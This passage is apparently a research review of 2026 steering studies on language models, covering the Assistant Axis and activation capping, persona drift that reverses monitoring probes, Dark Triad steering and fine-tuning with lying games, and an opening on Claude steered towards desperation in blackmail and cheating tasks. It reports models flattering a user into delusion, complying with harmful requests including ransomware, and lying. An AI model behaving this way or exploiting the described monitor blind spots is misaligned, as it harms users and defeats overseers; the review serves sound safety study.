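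The best evidence that the damage isn't inherent to the steered behavior comes from Li and Kasneci's *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?* (2026). They steered three models towards corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), power-seeking and self-awareness. On Llama-3.1-8B, steering raised the average unsafe-response rate from 1.5% to 12.5%. Removing the steering vector's overlap with the refusal direction lowered the rate only to 10.8%.

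Li and Kasneci then used an algorithm to search each steering vector for a component whose removal would restore refusals, keep the intended behavior and avoid extra refusals of harmless requests. Removing that component lowered the rate to 2.3%, and the steered behavior was on average at least as strong as before. Steering Llama in either direction had also weakened its refusals under five of the seven kinds of attack they tried, much as in the personality experiment, but only one direction weakened its refusals of plain harmful requests.

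They didn't test conscientiousness or agreeableness. If the method works for those traits, it would also show how much of the 81.8% is due to the traits themselves. If a vector still made Llama conscientious and agreeable but left its unsafe-response rate near 3%, that would mean the increase in unsafe responses came from something else in the original vector.

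## Steering towards the default assistant character

Steering Llama-3.1-8B towards conscientiousness and agreeableness made it refuse far fewer harmful requests. A developer could instead try to keep the model close to the character it was trained to play. Chat models begin as text predictors that can write as almost any character, and later training teaches them to respond as a helpful, harmless assistant by default. If the safety training is tied to that character, keeping the model in character should preserve its good behavior without the developer having to choose which human traits to strengthen.

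*The Assistant Axis* provides the best evidence for this approach. Its researchers studied Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

### Finding the axis

The researchers had each model play 275 characters, including reviewers, consultants, ghosts and bards. They wrote five system prompts per character and asked the same 240 questions with each prompt, which gave 1,200 responses per character. A judge model marked whether each response was fully in character, partly in character (the model still called itself an AI) or not in character. The researchers then averaged the activations for each character, keeping full and partial performances separate, which gave 377 to 463 role vectors per model.

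Principal component analysis finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most. Applied to these vectors, it found a direction with fantastical or bohemian characters at one end and evaluators, analysts or consultants at the other in all three models. The characters' positions along that direction were also similar across models, with correlations above 0.92.

The default assistant, meaning the model with no character to play, was 0.03 from the professional end of a scale that runs from 0 to 1 between the two most extreme characters. On each of the next nine directions, it was at least 0.27 from either end.

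For their experiments, the researchers used a simpler calculation that gives a similar direction:

Assistant Axis = (average activations as the default assistant) − (average activations when fully in character as someone else)

The projection of a model's activations onto this axis measures how assistant-like the model currently is.

### Conversations that cause drift

The researchers then ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects, with other AI models playing the user. All three models stayed close to the default when they helped with coding or writing. They moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical discussions about AI. They moved furthest when the user pressed them to reflect on their own workings, demanded that they describe their experiences, asked for a particular author's voice, or disclosed emotional distress.

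A model's position on the axis depended mostly on the user's latest message, although "drift" suggests a slow build-up. The content of that message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next response fell, but only 10% of the variation in how far the model moved from its previous response.

In one conversation, a user came to believe they were developing a new theory of AI consciousness with Qwen's help. Qwen hedged at first about whether it was aware, but its activations moved away from the assistant end as the user kept pushing. When the user mentioned that their family was worried, Qwen told them they weren't losing touch with reality and called them a pioneer. The researchers then replayed the same user messages while limiting how far the activations could drift. This time Qwen gave measured answers about AI consciousness and nudged the user towards healthier behavior.

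To test whether distance from the assistant predicts harm more generally, the researchers had the models answer ten harmless questions in each of the 275 roles and recorded the projection of each response. They then followed each of these 2,750 openings separately with each of 440 harmful questions. Distance from the assistant end correlated with the rate of harmful responses at 0.39 to 0.52.

This is a better test of forecasting than the persona vector experiments, because the outcome is separate from the quality measured and the measurement came before the harmful request. The correlations are around or above the top of the range of those between human personality and workplace misconduct. But each harm rate is an average over 440 questions, which is easier to predict than a single response, and the variation again came from the prompts.

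Responses near the assistant end were rarely followed by harmful ones. Farther away, the likelihood of harm depended on which character the model was playing. Models playing an angel and a demon were about equally far from the assistant end, but the demon gave more harmful responses. The projection can show that a model has left its usual character, but not which character it has adopted.

The assistant character may also be less stable during coding than those short conversations suggest. *ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) collected 57 real sessions with AI agents, mostly for coding. It gave 23 models an extract from one very long session, then asked them questions such as which programming language was their favorite. Seventeen of the models sounded less like a standard assistant after the extract than after meaningless filler of the same length, by at least 0.3 points on a scale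 from 0 to 3. In a September 2026 extension, Anthropic's Opus 5 shifted by 1.2 points and OpenAI's GPT-6 hardly shifted at all.

These scores measure tone and stated preferences. Naming Python as a favorite language, for example, doesn't make a model dangerous. The scores also depend on which model does the judging. Across all 57 sessions, five judge models disagreed even about the direction of the average shift.

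### Limiting the drift

The main safety test in *The Assistant Axis* used 1,100 prompts that tell a model to play a harmful character, such as a violent environmental extremist, and then ask a matching question. The three models gave harmful responses to 65.3–88.5% of these prompts, compared with 0.5–4.5% when they received only the questions.

Adding the axis to the models' activations significantly reduced harmful responses. The models usually gave a harmless answer rather than refusing. For example, when Llama played an extremist, it suggested boycotts rather than sabotage.

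Constant steering changes every response, including those that were already fine. The researchers therefore developed "activation capping", which acts only when the projection falls below a chosen minimum τ:

h′ = h − v × min(h · v − τ, 0)

Here h is the activations and v is the Assistant Axis, scaled to length 1. If the projection h · v is at least τ, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. Otherwise the formula adds just enough of v to bring the projection up to τ. For example, if h is (2, 5), v is (1, 0) and τ is 3, the projection is 2, so the formula adds v once and h′ is (3, 5). The second number stays the same because the second number of v is 0.

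The researchers set τ close to the typical value for the default assistant, so capping must also adjust many ordinary responses, presumably by small amounts. They applied capping at 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

Steering towards the default assistant character reduced harmful responses by nearly 60%. Performance on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence did not get worse, and some scores rose slightly. Few of the other interventions on broad traits have reduced harm this much with so little measured loss of performance.

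Capping doesn't fully solve the problem. A 60% cut from rates of 65% to 89% leaves harmful responses to between 26% and 35% of the prompts, many times the rate without a harmful character. The researchers also tried many combinations of layers and thresholds and picked the best using these same tests, so the benefit on new prompts may be smaller. They compared capping only with no intervention, so it's unclear how much capping along a random direction would have reduced harmful responses.

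The four capability tests also don't measure fiction writing, which is the ability most likely to get worse. Poets, playwrights and bards are far from the assistant, so a model held near the assistant end may write fiction less well.

Ding and colleagues tried to reverse drift in Qwen 3 32B by pushing its activations back along the axis. This restored the projection, but the answers became slightly less assistant-like (by 0.24 points), so a normal projection doesn't guarantee normal behavior. The experiment isn't a fair test of capping, because it steered at only one layer, and *The Assistant Axis* found that capping had a useful effect only when it covered several layers at once.

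### Why this may work better than a human trait

Psychologists derived the Big Five from differences between people, and a model's safety may not vary along the same traits. One end of the Assistant Axis is the character that developers trained to be safe. Steering a model towards that character should restore whatever the training instilled, even if no personality trait describes it.

This would also explain why steering Llama-3.1-8B towards a conscientious, agreeable character did almost as much damage as steering it towards a careless, hostile one. Both would have moved the model away from its default.

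A model could also take on many bad characters but has only one default, so a developer who holds it near the default assistant may not need to know which bad character it would otherwise have become. Vetter and colleagues found that the three features that caused the most misalignment in Gemma 2 9B each produced a different kind, so a developer who suppressed one of them would still have to deal with the others.

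However, the axis is more closely related to human personality than this explanation implies. When the researchers repeated their analysis with 240 traits instead of roles, the main direction ran roughly from conscientious to impulsive. In Llama, it ran more nearly from agreeable to antagonistic. These traits are much like the ones that backfired in the smaller Llama model.

Much of the axis also seems to exist before a model becomes an assistant. The researchers added it to the activations of versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B that had only been trained to predict text. The models then more often described themselves as friendly, kind or helpful, and gave their job as something like therapist or consultant. Later training apparently built the assistant from a subset of the human characters the model could already represent, then added details such as being an AI.

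I think the contrast used to build the vector explains this better than the absence of human personality does. A typical trait vector contrasts two sets of responses that the model was instructed to give, and neither set comes from the default assistant. The Assistant Axis compares the default with a wide range of performed roles, so it should capture what sets the default apart, including traits that people also have.

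Several other differences could account for the results:

- **The requests.** The prompts in *The Assistant Axis* work by giving the model a harmful character, so a push back towards the default directly opposes the attack. The experiments with conscientiousness used plain harmful requests, where the unsteered model had little room to improve.
- **The method.** Capping leaves activations alone if they are already in the normal range, while ordinary steering pushes all of them. This can't be the whole explanation, because simply adding the Assistant Axis also reduced harm.
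- **Refusal.** The axis may overlap with the refusal direction. But the models mostly gave harmless answers instead of refusing, so the axis must do more than trigger refusals.
- **The models.** Llama-3.1-8B is much smaller than the three models here, and steering towards human traits barely changed refusals in two larger models.

A direct comparison would cap the same model's activations separately along the Assistant Axis, a conscientiousness vector and a random vector, and test each version on plain requests and on role-play as harmful characters. Without that comparison, the results support steering towards the default character as a defense against harmful role-play, but they don't show that it is generally safer than steering towards a human trait.

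### Vectors that change with the persona

Drift creates another problem for trait vectors, which researchers usually extract while the model is behaving as the default assistant. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* (2026) extracted them again while models played other personas, and found that the direction for the same trait, such as assertiveness, varied between personas. The effect of steering on behavior and the ability of probes to detect the trait varied along with the direction.

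A monitor that uses a trait direction from the default assistant can underestimate changes in that trait when the model plays another persona. Suppose assertiveness points along (1, 0) in the default assistant and along (0.6, 0.8) in another persona. If the model becomes more assertive by 5 units while playing that persona, its activations move by (3, 4), but the monitor would register only 3 units. If the two directions were at right angles, it would register no change.

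A vector can even come to represent the opposite of what it originally did. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann et al., 2026) had models choose repeatedly between pairs of tasks and used the choices to score how much the model preferred each task. It then trained a linear probe to predict these scores from the model's activations, and the probe's weights form a "preference vector". When Gemma-3-27B was acting as the default assistant, the probe's predictions correlated at about 0.87 with the model's preferences among new tasks.

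The researchers then told Gemma to play an evil persona who enjoys cruelty. They compared the vector's scores for responses that carried out harmful requests and responses to similar harmless requests. On average, the harmful responses scored 4.52 points lower under the default assistant but 1.15 points higher under the evil persona. A separate model that only encoded the text of the same conversations showed no reversal, so the wording of the prompt probably doesn't explain the reversal in Gemma. In Qwen-3.5-122B, the gap narrowed but did not reverse.

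The vector therefore seems to track what the current persona favors, which is only sometimes what a developer would call good. Steering with it had correspondingly different effects. The researchers added it to Gemma's activations at 3% of their average length:

| Persona | Compliance with harmful requests | Judged evilness |
|---|---|---|
| Evil, no steering | 0% | 3.14 |
| Evil, steered | 95% | 4.9 |
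| Default assistant, steered | 45% | 1.02 |

The default assistant's evilness score stayed at 1.02, practically the bottom of the scale, at every steering strength. Yet at a strength of 5% of the average length, it complied with 65% of harmful requests, and some of its responses contained working ransomware code.

Gilg and colleagues conclude that the vector amplifies whichever persona is active. Part of the effect may simply be that steering removed a refusal, since the unsteered model in their example refused to play the evil persona at all. Whichever explanation is right, harmful compliance was 50 percentage points higher under one persona than under the other with the same vector at the same strength.

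The result of steering towards the assistant character matters most for the link between traits and harm. Gemma complied with nearly half of the harmful requests while its manner showed no detectable malice, so a malice score would not have warned a developer of the harmful compliance.

### Monitoring a model that has drifted

A monitor built from ordinary conversations is least reliable when the model is not acting as its usual character, which is also when harm is more likely. The monitor may become less sensitive, as in the assertiveness example, but it can also produce a strong signal in the wrong direction. Gemma's preference vector normally scored true statements higher than false ones, with a d of about 1.9. When the prompt told the model to be a compulsive liar, d became −1.84, so a lie detector using this vector would have flagged the true statements.

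How well a vector carries over also depends on how the model acquired the new persona. The preference vector still somewhat predicted the prompted evil persona's choices, with a correlation of 0.24. But when Gilg and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen-3.5-122B into a sadist, the assistant's preference vector correlated at −0.10 with the sadist's preferences, which made it essentially useless. Fine-tuning didn't always have this effect. A vector from the ordinary Llama-3.1-8B kept some predictive value in versions with fine-tuned personalities, including a misaligned one. Still, a developer can't assume that a monitor tested with persona prompts will also work after harmful fine-tuning.

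A monitoring probe better predicts the preferences of a new persona when trained on several personas. With the number of training tasks fixed at 2,000, its average correlation with the preferences of a persona left out of training rose from 0.49 with one training persona to 0.71 with four.

The Assistant Axis could also show when to distrust other monitors. If a model's projection onto the axis is far below normal, a low malice score should count as missing information, not reassurance. Capping might also help by keeping the model closer to the conditions in which developers built their vectors.

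Neither use is proven, and both would need testing on models that have drifted from the default assistant character. Steering vectors need the same test, because a strength that seems safe in the default assistant may have a much larger effect once the model has taken on another character.

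## Dark Triad traits and deception

Researchers can also study the link between traits and harm by deliberately giving a model undesirable traits and checking which harmful behaviors follow. Two experiments in 2026 did this with the Dark Triad traits of Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. In one, activation steering made the model more exploitative and callous but no more deceptive. In the other, fine-tuned models also told more lies.

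The disagreement affects how developers should test models for safety. If antisocial behaviors rise and fall together, a test for lying also gives some evidence about whether a model would exploit people. Otherwise, developers need to test for each behavior separately.

### Steering three features

Berg and Lulla (2026), in *Exploitation Without Deception*, steered Llama-3.3-70B with sparse autoencoder features. To find the features, they gave the model 140 statements from questionnaires on dark traits. The model responded to each in two or three sentences, once as a Machiavellian person who exploits and deceives without remorse and once as a kind and honest person. The three features that best distinguished the dark responses were labeled "manipulation and control", "disregard for societal expectations" and "acting without consequences".

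The researchers added all three features at once and gave the model five tests:

- the Short Dark Triad, a questionnaire with nine statements about oneself for each trait
- a questionnaire on empathy
- 12 everyday situations, written for the experiment, that offer a chance to exploit, deceive, neglect or attack someone, or to show off
- 20 moral dilemmas about whether a harmful act is acceptable
- a sender-receiver game, in which the model can mislead another player

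The average score across the 12 situations rose from 1.38 to 2.15 on a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 is the darkest choice. Four situations account for about three quarters of the rise. Scores rose from 2 to 4 for both reporting a colleague's error for personal advantage and claiming credit for a team's work. They rose from 2 to 3.6 for letting a misunderstanding persist because it was useful, and from 2 to 3.4 for retaliating against a public insult.

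On the empathy questionnaire, callousness rose from 1.77 to 3.73, while the ability to recognize other people's feelings fell only from 3.92 to 3.50. People with strong Dark Triad traits have a similar profile. They understand what others feel but don't share it.

The 12 situations measure what the model says it would do in specific cases, though Berg and Lulla generously call them a test of behavior. The model answered each one with a single digit, after a system prompt told it that it was taking a personality questionnaire. These answers are closer to behavior than a general self-description is, but the model did not exploit or attack anyone, even in simulation.

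### An effect size of 10.62

The headline result is a standardized difference of 10.62 on the 12 situations. The published averages and standard deviations nearly reproduce it:

s = √[(0.05² + 0.09²) / 2] = 0.073

d = (2.15 − 1.38) / 0.073 = 10.6

The divisor in d, 0.073, is the spread among five runs of the same model, which inflates d just as in other studies that use repeated runs. With 12 questions, that spread is equivalent to changing the score on one question by less than one point.

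Another result in the same experiment shows how little these d values mean. A different set of features lowered the average from 1.38 to 1.33, roughly half a point on one of the 12 questions, and that change has a d of −1.55. A d of that size would be remarkable in a study of people, but Berg and Lulla sensibly treat it as no measurable change. A prompt that told the model to be Machiavellian produced a d of 107.

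The 12 situations come without human scores, so we can't express the result in human standard deviations. We can for the Short Dark Triad, because *Psychometric Properties of the Slovak Version of Short Dark Triad* lists the standard deviations among 588 people. The table shows the rise in each of the model's scores divided by the human standard deviation.

| Trait | Rise under steering (scale 1–5) | Human standard deviation | Rise in human standard deviations |
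|---|---|---|---|
| Psychopathy | 1.35 | 0.66 | 2.1 |
| Machiavellianism | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.8 |
| Narcissism | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.6 |

These changes are substantial, but much smaller than the d of 10.09 that Berg and Lulla report for the whole questionnaire. The steered model's psychopathy score of 3.00 is about 1.4 standard deviations above the average in the Slovak sample, where the highest score was 4.3. Steering gave the model a personality that would be unpleasant in a person but that some people do have.

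### Whether deception stayed the same

In each of six rounds of the sender-receiver game, the model is given the payoffs of two options, A and B, for itself and another player, then sends a message recommending one. The other player trusts the message, so the model can sometimes gain by recommending the option that is worse for that player.

The model's answers were identical with and without steering. Berg and Lulla conclude that exploitation and deception may depend on separate mechanisms, and suggest that safety training has made models resistant to lying in particular.

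The game can't support that conclusion, because the answers also stayed the same when a system prompt told the model that it was deeply Machiavellian and manipulated others for personal gain. A test whose results don't change under such an explicit prompt probably can't detect a subtler change either.

The researchers' checks suggest why. When they swapped the order of the two messages, the model switched its numerical answer, so it was following the content of the messages. But when they swapped the payoffs of the two options, it still recommended option B. Whether a message was a lie therefore depended on which option the experimenters had made better for the other player. When the model could explain its choice in rounds where both options paid it the same, it sometimes claimed that the outcome was better for itself.

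A better game would make A the best option for the other player in half the rounds and B the best in the other half. A model that always recommends B would then lie half the time, and any change from that rate would mean that its recommendations depended on the payoffs.

An older study, *Deception Abilities Emerged in Large Language Models* (2023), gave ChatGPT and GPT-4 tasks in which they could make a false recommendation or attach a false label. Both deceived more often after a prompt that induced Machiavellianism. The models tended to refuse such prompts, so the experiment used two tricks to get around their safeguards, and those tricks may account for part of the increase.

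Two of the 12 situations are better evidence for the claim that steering did not change deception. One involves letting a colleague take the blame for something, and the other involves hiding a car's defect from a buyer. Both scored 1.00, the lowest possible value, with and without steering.

The Machiavellian prompt raised both deception scores, although steering changed neither. Under the prompt, the model averaged 4.83 across the 12 situations, or 58 of a possible 60 points. Because only two points were missing, each deception question must have scored at least 3, so the prompt must have raised each score by at least two points.

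But a score of exactly 1.00 can hide a real change. The experiment used a temperature of 0.5, which makes the chance of each answer proportional to the square of its original probability. If steering raised the original probability of answering 2 instead of 1 from almost zero to 10%, the model would answer 2 only about 1.2% of the time (0.01 / (0.81 + 0.01)). All five runs would then answer 1 in about 94% of such experiments.

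The result also depends on which questions count as deception. Berg and Lulla classify letting a useful misunderstanding persist as exploitation, although it leaves someone with a false belief, just as hiding the car's defect does. They classify claiming credit for a team's work as grandiosity. Steering raised both scores sharply, and in the moral dilemmas it also made the model endorse hiding a sexually transmitted disease from a partner.

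Steering increased some kinds of deception, if deception means leading someone to believe something false or leaving them to believe it. The evidence supports the narrower claim that the steered model became more willing to benefit from false impressions but still rejected two blatant cases of deception.

### Features chosen by their labels

Berg and Lulla also tried a quicker way of finding features by searching feature labels for words such as "narcissistic". This produced three different features, labeled "threats", "narcissistic" and "Machiavellian concepts". Steering with them raised the Short Dark Triad score from 2.56 to 2.96 but did not raise the score on the 12 situations. The researchers conclude that features chosen by label change what a model reports about itself but not what it does.

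This is unsurprising because labels usually describe the text in which a feature is most active, and a feature that is active in discussions of narcissists need not make a model act narcissistically. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) makes the general point that a feature's activity alone can't establish what it causes.

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, steered two small models with features whose labels referred to an AI's disclaimers about itself. Steering produced a collective "we" in one model and, eventually, a contemplative voice in the other.

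The problem may be the usual labels rather than the features. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) labeled features by a different method and found that they steered models about as well as LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning. A feature labeled "malice" may therefore fail to suppress malice, but a developer may be able to find another that works.

Among the three features that did change the model's choices, a feature's effect on one antisocial measure didn't reliably predict its effect on another. On its own, "disregard for societal expectations" raised the score on the 12 situations the most, by 0.34 points, but didn't change how often the model endorsed harm in clear-cut moral dilemmas. "Acting without consequences" raised the score by almost as much, 0.32 points, and increased endorsement of harm in those dilemmas from 20% to 36%.

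In Berg and Lulla's results, the three features had a combined effect of 0.77 on the overall score, less than the 0.85 sum of their separate effects (0.19, 0.34 and 0.32). Berg and Lulla nevertheless describe the features as working synergistically, with a combined effect larger than the sum. Some individual answers changed only when all three features were active, but this could happen without any special interaction if an answer changes only when the total steering is strong enough.

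With five features at the same strength, the model gave usable answers to only three of the 12 situations, so there was little room to steer it more strongly.

### Steering away from dark traits

A developer would want to subtract such features to make a model less harmful. When Berg and Lulla subtracted the three features, the model endorsed more harm.

The moral dilemmas are the relevant test, and each comes in two versions. In the clear-cut version, the harm achieves too little to justify it, as when someone smothers a baby to avoid capture. In the other version, the harm prevents something worse, such as death. The next table shows how often the model endorsed the harmful act in each version, along with its score on the 12 situations.

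| Condition | 12 situations (1–5) | Harm endorsed, clear-cut | Harm endorsed, larger benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1.38 | 20% | 20% |
| Towards dark traits, half strength | 1.60 | 18% | 40% |
| Towards dark traits | 2.15 | 48% | 50% |
| Away from dark traits | 1.33 | 40% | 36% |
| Features chosen by label | 1.33 | 46% | 56% |
| Machiavellian prompt | 4.83 | 40% | 50% |

Steering away from dark traits raised the endorsement of harm in clear-cut dilemmas from 20% to 40%. The Short Dark Triad score improved only slightly, from 2.56 to 2.51, so a developer who checked only that score would have missed the increase.

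As with refusals in Llama-3.1-8B, comparing the two steering directions separates the effect of steering itself from the effect of its direction. For clear-cut dilemmas, the effect common to both directions is (48 + 40)/2 − 20, or 24 percentage points. The effect that depends on direction is only (48 − 40)/2, or 4 points, so most of the increase occurred regardless of direction.

On the 12 situations, by contrast, the score rose by 0.77 points with steering in one direction and fell by 0.05 in the other. We would expect this if the features control something like exploitativeness and the model started near the bottom of the scale.

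The dilemma results may mostly reflect a general disturbance to the model. Every intervention at full strength, and the prompt too, brought endorsement of harm in clear-cut dilemmas to between 40% and 48%, including the features chosen by label, which supposedly changed only self-description. Steering with random features would have tested this explanation, but the experiment didn't include it. Vetter and colleagues found that random features almost never caused misalignment in the models they studied, so disturbance alone may not explain the results.

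The sample also has only ten clear-cut dilemmas, so a rise from 20% to 40% means that the model's answers changed on two of them. The evidence that downward steering fails to reduce harm is stronger than the evidence that it doubles harm in general.

The separate traits didn't all fall under downward steering either. Machiavellianism went from 3.00 to 2.64 and psychopathy from 1.65 to 1.43, but narcissism rose to 3.47, slightly higher than when the researchers steered towards dark traits. Subtracting a feature that makes a model worse evidently doesn't give the model the opposite character.

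### Fine-tuning on questionnaire answers

The second experiment changed models' weights instead of their activations. The researchers fine-tuned four OpenAI models from the GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 families, two of Google's Gemini Flash models, and the same Llama model that Berg and Lulla steered. The training data consisted entirely of answers to personality questionnaires. The models learned to answer that they strongly agreed with statements such as "It is wise to flatter important people".

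The training sets were tiny, with 36 answers for Machiavellianism, 40 for narcissism and up to 64 for psychopathy. The researchers trained a "dark" version of each model on all three sets and "light" versions on the opposite answers.

They then tested every version five times on the Short Dark Triad, which shares no statements with the training data, and on empathy questions, moral dilemmas and a sender-receiver game. The table compares the combined dark versions with the original models. Each d is calculated as if the two groups were equal in size, and its standard deviation includes differences both between models and between runs.

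| Measure | Original models | Dark models | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machiavellianism score (1–5) | 2.73 | 3.99 | 2.4 |
| Harm endorsed, clear-cut dilemmas | 22.3% | 44.3% | 1.3 |
| Harm endorsed, larger benefit | 49.6% | 71.9% | 1.5 |
| Lies told, out of three | 1.03 | 1.44 | 0.8 |
| Prosocial honesty, out of three | 2.41 | 2.31 | −0.15 |

The last row counts truthful messages in rounds designed to measure honesty that benefits others. Dark training barely changed it.

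The share of variation explained by the type of training, across all the dark, light and original versions, shows the same decline. It was 0.65 for the overall Dark Triad score, 0.32 for lies and 0.05 for prosocial honesty. Training on questionnaire answers largely determined how a model answered another questionnaire, but it had less effect on what the model did in the game.

These shares can't be compared directly with squared correlations from human studies. The researchers pushed models towards both extremes of each trait, so the traits varied far more than they do in an ordinary group of people. When a trait varies more, it accounts for a larger share of the variation in the outcome, even if each step along the trait has the same effect.

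The training data contained no instructions to deceive or cause harm, as the researchers stress, but it did contain opinions about lying. The Machiavellian models learned to disagree strongly that honesty is always the best policy and that there is no excuse for lying, and to agree strongly that they would cheat if they were unlikely to get caught, so some increase in lying is unsurprising. The system prompt also instructed the models to emulate behavior associated with specific traits, so part of the effect may come from following instructions.

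Still, the models didn't simply repeat the statements about lying in their training data. The narcissistic models told the most lies, 1.62 out of three compared with 1.43 for the Machiavellian ones, even though the narcissism questionnaire contains much less about lying. It does include statements about manipulating people and making them believe anything.

### More lies or more guessing

The increase in lies may only mean that the models were choosing messages at random. A player who did so would tell 1.5 lies out of three on average, with a standard deviation of 0.87. The models had nearly the same results, with an average of 1.53 for the psychopathic models (standard deviation 0.84) and 1.43 for the Machiavellian models (standard deviation 0.86).

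The researchers acknowledge that fine-tuning left the models with limited general usability and worse at following instructions. The models had learned to produce one kind of short answer. A model that no longer understood the game would guess, and because the original models lied in only about a third of the rounds, guessing would look like increased dishonesty.

Guessing can't explain all the results. Guessing would also give an average of 1.5 on prosocial honesty, but the combined dark models scored 2.31. In the dilemmas where harm has a larger benefit, their endorsement of harm rose from 50%, the rate guessing would produce, to 72%. The evidence that dark training made models more accepting of harm is therefore stronger than the evidence that it made them lie.

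A fixed preference for one answer could mislead in the same way. In the steering experiment, Llama kept recommending option B regardless of the payoffs. If fine-tuning weakened or reversed a preference like that, the number of lies could change without any change in honesty.

The two experiments may disagree less than they seem to. The steering experiment used a game that could hardly have detected an increase in lying, while the fine-tuning experiment found an increase that may partly reflect confusion. But the interventions did differ in strength. Fine-tuning raised all three traits by about two human standard deviations, while steering did this only for psychopathy. Steering raised narcissism, the trait whose training produced the most lies, by only 0.6 standard deviations. The fine-tuning figures are also averages over seven models, so a Llama model could have stayed the same without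 this showing in the results.

### The same traits in people

In the fine-tuning experiment, 318 people were given many of the same tests before the models were trained, and 277 of them provided complete data. A form of regression that drops weak predictors and shrinks the rest towards zero was then used to predict each person's traits from their empathy scores and behavior. A forecast of misconduct would instead predict behavior from traits.

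Lying in the sender-receiver game had a small positive weight in predicting narcissism (0.09) and dropped out of the regressions for Machiavellianism and psychopathy. The researchers see a parallel with the models, in which narcissistic training produced the most lies. But the human evidence for this parallel is very weak. The narcissism regression had an R² of −0.09 on people it hadn't been fitted to, so guessing the average for everyone would have worked better.

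Larger studies that observed cheating give a better estimate of how these traits relate to deception in people. Markowitz (2025), in *From vulnerability to duplicity*, gave 784 students eight scrambled words to solve, three of which had no solution. Each claim to have solved one of those three counted as cheating, so scores ran from 0 to 3, as the models' lie counts did. Cheating scores correlated at 0.06 with Machiavellianism, 0.13 with narcissism and 0.10 with psychopathy, as measured by the Short Dark Triad.

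The results were different when students reported their own lying. Machiavellianism correlated at 0.26 with the number of white lies they said they told in a day, and psychopathy at 0.27 with the number of big lies. Narcissism had almost no relation to either, although it had the strongest link with actual cheating. As in the research on workplace misconduct, the correlations look larger when the same person reports both the trait and the behavior.

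Rassin, de Roos and van Dongen (2024), in *Dark personality traits and deception, and the short dark tetrad*, used a similar trick with 751 people, offering them a chance to win €10 for doing well on 20 number puzzles, seven of which were impossible. About 10% claimed to have solved more than the 13 solvable puzzles. Lying correlated at 0.12 with Machiavellianism, 0.10 with narcissism, 0.15 with psychopathy and 0.16 with sadism. The trait scores of liars and truth-tellers overlapped so much that the researchers found no useful cutoff for telling them apart.

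These correlations would still imply a noticeable effect if someone could raise the traits a lot. Because lying was rare in the puzzle study, its correlation of 0.15 with psychopathy corresponds to a correlation of about 0.26 between psychopathy and an underlying tendency to lie. If that link were entirely causal, raising everyone's psychopathy by 2.1 standard deviations, as steering did to Llama, would increase the share of liars from 10% to about 22%. An increase of that size would be hard to detect with two questions that the model answers identically in every run.

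The same reasoning gives a rough forecast for the fine-tuned models. In a regression based on the correlations Markowitz reports, the weights on the three traits sum to 0.19. Raising all three traits by two standard deviations would raise cheating by nearly 0.4 standard deviations, again assuming that the link is entirely causal. The dark models' lies rose by about 0.8 standard deviations.

The human figures therefore correctly predicted a rise, but one about half as large as observed. This is weak evidence because the tasks differ, the models' standard deviation partly measures randomness between runs, and guessing may account for some of the observed rise.

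### One dark character or several

Training a model on one Dark Triad trait raised its scores on all three. Even the models trained on answers about psychopathy or narcissism scored highest on Machiavellianism. The training seems to have produced a generally bad character more than the specific trait it targeted.

Prompts can have the same effect. Beautiful Minds' *What AI Gets Wrong When It Plays a Personality*, written by a developer of one of the scales used, describes a comparison of 404 people with GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek. When the models played characters with dark traits, their moral judgments shifted in the same direction as those of people with these traits, but much further. The characters disregarded moral norms almost completely and responded in much the same way whichever dark trait they had.

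A model with a generally bad character might still not show every kind of bad behavior. Ferraz, Olah and colleagues (2026), in *When artificial minds negotiate*, prompted 17 open models with five levels of the dark factor, the core that the dark traits share. The models then played a game about dividing €40. As proposers, they could offer an even split or keep €32 and offer €8. As responders, they could accept the €8 offer or reject it and leave both players with nothing.

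Fair offers fell from 91% at the lowest level to 17% at the highest. But responders accepted about 80% of unfair offers whatever their personality, even though the prompts changed how they talked about fairness when explaining their decisions.

This is better evidence than the sender-receiver game that one antisocial behavior can change without another changing, because the same prompts clearly affected one decision in the game and not the other. It also shows that a model can express a trait convincingly in its explanations while its choices stay the same. However, the result doesn't show how a trait would affect choices that the prompt hardly mentions. The prompt for the highest level described someone who ruthlessly pursues their own interests, which is close to an instruction to keep the €32.

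### The "light" models

In this research, the light models come closest to what developers want, because their training pushed them away from all three dark traits. Their Dark Triad scores averaged 1.89, well below those of the original models. The researchers call this "bidirectional control".

That claim is about questionnaire scores. The rates at which the light models lied or endorsed harm appear only in supplementary charts, with no figures in the written results. Both rates had room to fall, since the original models lied about a third of the time and endorsed harm in 22% of clear-cut dilemmas.

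Roshni Lulla, who ran the steering experiment with Cameron Berg, has described a weaker effect from prompts. In Crable's *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?*, Lulla says that a model given very prosocial prompts doesn't become as empathetic as one might expect and is "just kind of neutral". This fits the experiments in which prompts for agreeableness or conscientiousness added little to what training had instilled.

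A lower Dark Triad score is also easy to produce without any change in behavior. *Faking Good and Faking Bad in LLMs* (2026) told models to answer dark-trait questionnaires as if they wanted to make a good or a bad impression. Prompts to make a good impression reliably shifted the scores, while prompts to make a bad one had weaker and less consistent effects. Job-related scenarios changed the answers more than legal ones.

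Training a model to give virtuous answers to a questionnaire may teach it little more than how to appear virtuous. To find out, researchers would have to give the light models a sender-receiver game with balanced options and check whether they lie less often than the original models.

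## Manipulation and cheating under steering towards desperation or calm

The Dark Triad experiments mostly relied on what models said they would do, including when asked about exploiting other people. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) examines what a steered model does in simulated work tasks where it can blackmail someone or cheat. The researchers steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 towards emotions such as desperation and calm rather than personality traits.

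### Vectors for 171 emotions

The researchers listed 171 words for emotions, from "happy" and "afraid" to "brooding", and had Claude write short stories in which characters experience each one. They fed the stories back through the model, recorded its activations and extracted the pattern characteristic of each emotion, its emotion vector. They chose the stories by emotion, not by conduct, so a link between an emotion vector and blackmail isn't circular in the way a link between an honesty score and lying can be.

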